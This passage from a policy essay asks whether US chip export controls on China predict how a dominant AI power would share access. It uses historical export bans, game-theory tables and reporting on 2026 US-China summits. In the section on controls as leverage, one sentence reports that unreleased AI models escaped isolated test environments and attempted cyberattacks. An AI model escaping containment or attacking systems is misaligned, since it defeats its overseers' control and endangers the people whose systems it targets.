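Changes of leader explain little of this. Clinton's administration defended the encryption controls before loosening them, and kept degrading GPS for seven years before stopping. In Britain, the Conservatives had replaced the Whigs in 1841, but Gladstone thought the Whigs would also have repealed the machinery ban, and a parliamentary committee had recommended repeal before they left office. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted closer nuclear cooperation with Britain, but the main change in the law took more than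 five years. The clearest effect of a change of leader was in the other direction, when Roosevelt's personal promises lost much of their force after his death.

Commercial pressure mattered a great deal for machines and encryption, but its effect is hard to separate from that of rivals' progress, because an exporter's strongest complaint is that a foreigner is making the sale instead. The machinery case allows a rough test. British machine-makers wanted to export in both 1825 and 1843, but in 1825 foreign workshops made hardly any machinery, and Parliament kept the ban. By 1843, an Italian buyer who had hoped to order from England had told Gladstone that he had gone to Belgium. Lobbying kept the issue under discussion, but Belgian competition probably determined when the government lifted the ban.

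In the nuclear case, rivals mattered even though there was little commercial pressure. Once Britain had its own hydrogen bomb design, American secrecy kept little from it, and cooperation could save both countries work in competing with the Soviet Union.

GPS fits this explanation worst, because the United States shared more while its lead was growing. Russia's rival system had lost more than half its satellites by 2000, and Europe's was still a plan. American companies that sold receivers did want a better signal, and a good American signal weakened the case for building a European system. Even so, of the four cases, GPS best supports the view that a secure leader will be generous.

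### How far the cases can be trusted

These four cases disprove only the claim that exclusion always lasts. They don't show how often exclusion ends, because people remember them as restrictions that ended. The Jackson-Vanik and Wolf amendments have the opposite bias, since people remember them for having lasted.

A 1949 act made American controls on trade with communist countries permanent in peacetime. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of Britain's part in these controls, summarises work by the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, who found that the basic aim of keeping a technological lead stayed the same for decades, through détente and after the Soviet collapse. Washington also pressed its allies to follow its rules when re-exporting American goods. British officials complained about lost trade but worked within the system, and they generally did not get it abolished.

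The United States has also restricted access it once allowed. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes how it let China launch American-made satellites until 1997, then blocked the launches out of concern about what China was learning. At the time, Washington was loosening its encryption rules. A historian of the late 1990s could therefore find a government opening up or closing down, depending on the technology studied.

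Clinton's decisions on encryption and GPS did not reflect a general wish to give up American leadership either. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces Joe Biden's chip strategy to an idea that Washington embraced under Clinton, that civilian market leadership and military leadership support each other. Selling encryption abroad served that idea at least as well as banning its export did.

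How long each restriction lasted is more useful than the fact that it ended. All five restrictions were still in effect ten years after their starting dates in the table, though the GPS one had only weeks left. After 25 years, the two British bans remained, but the three American restrictions had ended, at least for the main users concerned. For the chip restrictions, which date from October 2022, the ten-year mark is 2032 and the 25-year mark is 2047. This small record suggests that present chip policy would be a decent guide to how a dominant power would behave if one emerged around 2030, but a poor guide if it emerged at mid-century.

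Famous restrictions usually last a long time, so the ten-year result applies better to the core controls on China, which have already lasted four years, than to BIS rules in general.

Controls on chips may also take longer to fail than controls on looms did. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, points out that 19th-century exporters could load illegal machinery at major ports and insure it against discovery, whereas many foreign companies now go out of their way to obey American rules. Chip-making equipment is also harder to copy than a spinning jenny, which a good mechanic could reproduce, because it has thousands of parts, many of which only specialised suppliers can make. If exclusion ends because rivals catch up, it could last much longer this time.

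None of these leaders was dominant in the way some people expect an AI leader to be. Britain could not stop Belgian workshops from competing with its own, and the United States could not stop foreigners from writing encryption software. The closest case was the American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. During those years the United States tightened exclusion, withholding the capability even from the ally that had helped to build it. According to Turchetti, it also tried to use the monopoly as diplomatic leverage, especially against the Soviet Union. But it did not start a war to prevent a Soviet bomb. Even this monopoly fell short of dominance, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe in return.

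The pressures that ended most of these restrictions would be weak if one state were truly dominant. Britain allowed its machines to be exported after Belgium could make them, and the United States shared bomb designs with Britain after Britain had its own. If a leading state used AI to speed up its AI research, others might never catch up enough to make secrecy pointless. The four cases would then give little reason to expect that state to share chips or model weights, even if earlier leaders eventually relented.

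GPS is a more hopeful precedent for sharing the benefits, because the United States improved the signal when no rival was close. Foreigners got a better service but not the means to run it, since the United States kept the satellites and the power to deny the signal in a region. It also gave up little by including them, because a satellite sends out the same signal however many people use it. Every answer from an AI model, by contrast, takes up chips that the model's owner could have used for something else.

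## How exclusion could bring about the conduct it seems to predict

A dominant United States might withhold AI from China because of how China had reacted to losing access to chips in the 2020s. Today's policy would then help predict later conduct even if it revealed nothing about the officials who made it. Laws and agencies within the United States can also keep the exclusion in place.

1. The United States withholds advanced chips from China and gives no sign of when it will stop.
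2. Chinese leaders conclude that they will be shut out whatever they do.
3. They build their own supply chain and retaliate where they can.
4. American officials now face a more independent and more hostile rival, and treat this as a reason to keep it out.
5. The United States becomes dominant under a government that would otherwise have shared, and that government withholds AI from a country it regards as an enemy.

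### Why a rival might stop expecting access

The second and third steps follow Dale Copeland's theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that trade keeps the peace only while a dependent country expects it to continue. A country that relies on foreign supplies benefits while they last, but suffers badly if it loses them after organising its economy around them.

Suppose access to American chips is worth 10 to China if it lasts, while relying on the chips and then losing them would cost 20. If q is the chance that access lasts, relying on American chips is worth

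10q − 20(1 − q)

Relying on the chips has a positive value only if q is above two-thirds. The value is 4 when q is 80% and −5 when q is 50%. At 50%, China should make its own chips even if they are worse.

One of Copeland's main cases is Japan, which bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After Washington cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders expected their position to get worse every month and chose war. But Washington was responding to Japan's war in China and its occupation of southern Indochina, so the embargo hastened a conflict that Japan's own aims had started. China can also reduce its dependence by building more chip factories, whereas Japan could not create oil fields.

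Chinese leaders have some reason to put q below two-thirds. In Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that Washington first presented its controls as covering a narrow set of technologies, then gradually widened them. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expected still tighter controls and agreed that these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

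China has also bought fewer American chips than it could have. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributes it to China's efforts to develop its own chips. If China expected to lose access, it was right to be careful, since Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips by late November.

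But China might have done much of this anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China's drive to make its own technology began long before the United States restricted AI chips. Rhodium Group has written that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" that drive. If both are right, the controls only accelerated it.

### How defensive moves come to look hostile

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two models of how rivals come into conflict. In the spiral model, neither side wants domination. Each takes precautions that make the other less safe, believes its own peaceful intentions are obvious, and therefore reads the other's precautions as aggression. In the deterrence model, one side really is aggressive, and concessions encourage it to demand more. A government that picks the wrong model can cause the outcome it was trying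 to avoid, either by being firm in a spiral or by making concessions to an aggressor.

Some recent statements fit a spiral. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see containing China as the motive both for American proposals to slow AI development and for American refusals to do so. If those experts speak for Beijing, it would take even an American proposal made purely for safety as confirmation of its fears.

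The same statements fit the deterrence model. The cyberattacks may be real, but hackers may have launched them for reasons unrelated to chips. Exclusion can be self-fulfilling only to the extent that it caused China's hostility.

Complete dominance would weaken the last step, because a government that no rival could harm would have less reason to fear a hostile China. That government might still refuse China medicines out of resentment, and it would still have a reason to withhold AI capability itself, in the form of chips and model weights. Exclusion is therefore most likely to be self-fulfilling when dominance is partial and the government is withholding that capability.

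Other countries could also be affected. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. If a country turned to Chinese AI because it doubted it would keep its access to American technology, a dominant United States might later treat that country as a route for technology to reach China.

### Controls as leverage for a deal

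Restrictions could also make later sharing more likely, if a rival changes its conduct to get them lifted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 article by the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes using pressure this way. Shortly before it appeared, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, after unreleased models escaped from isolated test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

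A made-up example shows what such a threat needs to work. Suppose the throttling consists of tighter chip restrictions, which would leave China worse off by 3.

| Outcome | Value to China without throttling | Value to China with throttling |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 6 | 3 |
| Equal slowdown | 4 | 1 |
| Slowdown that keeps China second | −2 | −5 |

Without a threat, China prefers no deal (6) to an equal slowdown (4). If it would be throttled only for refusing, it accepts the equal slowdown, because refusing would then give it 3. It rejects permanent second place with or without the threat. If it expects the throttling to continue after it agrees, it also rejects the equal slowdown, because it would get 1 for agreeing and 3 for refusing. Thomas Schelling made the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will end the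 punishment.

Amodei's plan for coordinating with China on safety provides neither the equal terms nor the assurance, because it keeps the American lead and the export controls. China might still accept small safety measures that require little sacrifice, but if these numbers are right, it would refuse a general slowdown.

The United States might also refuse an equal deal. If chip controls work, they widen the American lead, so the United States has more to lose by letting China catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

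Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that chips provide enough leverage. Smugglers get around the controls, developers do more with less computing power, and countries increasingly gain an advantage by putting AI to use quickly, which often doesn't require the largest models. In the example, if leaks and better software reduced the harm of throttling from 3 to 1, China would get 5 by refusing a deal and 4 by accepting one, so it would refuse.

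The November rule on renting compute addresses part of this objection. Chatham House had itself recommended checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud, setting thresholds on computing power and limiting what users can run. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would halve the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, which suggests that Washington still has something substantial to trade. Its value will fall if Chinese factories catch up, so the best time to trade it is probably the next few years.

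Chatham House advises middle powers not to base their security on AI systems they don't control, because American policy is so unpredictable. Chinese planners could draw the same conclusion from the same record, so inconsistent policy can weaken American leverage even when export controls are strong.

The United States has so far achieved little of this kind by bargaining with chip controls. In October 2025 Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing paused restrictions on rare-earth exports. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the Chinese restrictions as retaliation, so Washington mostly regained what it had lost by introducing the rule. Six weeks later Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China. The Carnegie Endowment noted that he apparently got nothing from Beijing in return. Trump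 did bargain with Nvidia over its earlier, weaker chips. According to Perry World House, he first asked for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%, but a payment from Nvidia gives China no reason to change its conduct.

### What would show which route is operating

To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to tell Beijing what would end them, and the condition would have to be one China could meet. China could do nothing to satisfy "when our lead is secure," because that depends on American progress, but it could choose to accept a verified limit on the size of training runs.

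A stated condition can still fail, as the Jackson-Vanik amendment did at first. Moscow called its emigration test interference and withdrew from a trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Copeland treats détente as a case in which hopes of trade had moderated Soviet policy, and the amendment damaged those hopes. Congress also kept the amendment long after Russia had passed the test. A Chinese official who knew this history would want a private offer and a deadline for Congress to act.

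China's reaction to looser controls would also be informative. If Chinese companies placed large orders when rules relaxed and Beijing slowed its spending on domestic chips, then expected access to American chips would still be influencing Beijing's plans. If Beijing kept spending regardless, either it had already given up on American supply or it had never wanted to depend on it. The few H200 orders suggest one of these two explanations, but one year of a changeable policy is too little evidence to tell which.

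The talks of autumn 2026 provide some early evidence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

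None of this concerned access to chips. The trade boards from the presidents' May summit in Beijing had also left advanced chips and export controls "outside the room", in the words of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Some Chinese observers were hopeful anyway. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) that month called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

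Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on renting compute took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Washington was therefore treating safety and chips as separate issues, though it would have to link them to use chips as leverage.

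China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the new rule, which fits the spiral model. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing needed to "negotiate night and day" with friendly officials in Washington to stop further controls, which suggests that the pressure also gave China a reason to bargain. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University did not expect any summit to change America's basic choice to compete with China. If Beijing agrees with Zhu, it may bargain for delays while planning for permanent exclusion.

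Trump assured Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance expires in January 2029 at the latest, when Trump's term ends. A chip factory takes years to build, so the assurance would be of little use to Chinese companies deciding whether to build one.

The autumn talks count against an extreme spiral, since two governments that were tightening restrictions on each other could still agree on military AI and accidents. The talks provide almost no support for the leverage route. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce is due to end on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An American offer to relax particular chip rules for a verifiable Chinese commitment on AI would be the first clear sign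 of leverage at work.

### How this changes the forecast

Under the earlier formula, today's policy is no evidence of later conduct unless today's disposition lasts. That assumption is false for both routes, because a new president would inherit the hostility or the deal.

Suppose that a dominant American government, if it were free to choose and wanted to share, would share with a cooperative China 80% of the time and with a hostile China 30% of the time.

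| Effect of today's controls | Chance that China is cooperative later | Chance that the willing government shares with it |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, for comparison | 70% | 65% |
| Controls provoke hostility | 40% | 50% |
| Controls lead to a deal | 90% | 75% |

The estimates used earlier for legislation imply about a 25% chance that the United States becomes dominant with a government that is both willing and free to share. Multiplying the controls' effects by that chance gives a fall of about 3.7 percentage points in the overall probability of sharing with China if the controls provoke hostility, and a rise of about 2.5 points if they lead to a deal.

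An observer who learns that the controls exist should change their estimate much less than this. Under the earlier guess that 95 of 100 excluders and 80 of 100 sharers would restrict chips, the observer already thought controls were 87.5% likely and had allowed for most of their effect, so only the remaining eighth is new. The formula's fall of 1.6 points for the core controls would become about 2.1 points if the controls provoke hostility and about 1.3 if they lead to a deal. These figures leave out the possibility that a dominant China would retaliate against the United States for years of exclusion.

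A president deciding whether to keep the controls should count their whole effect, because the decision could still change what happens.
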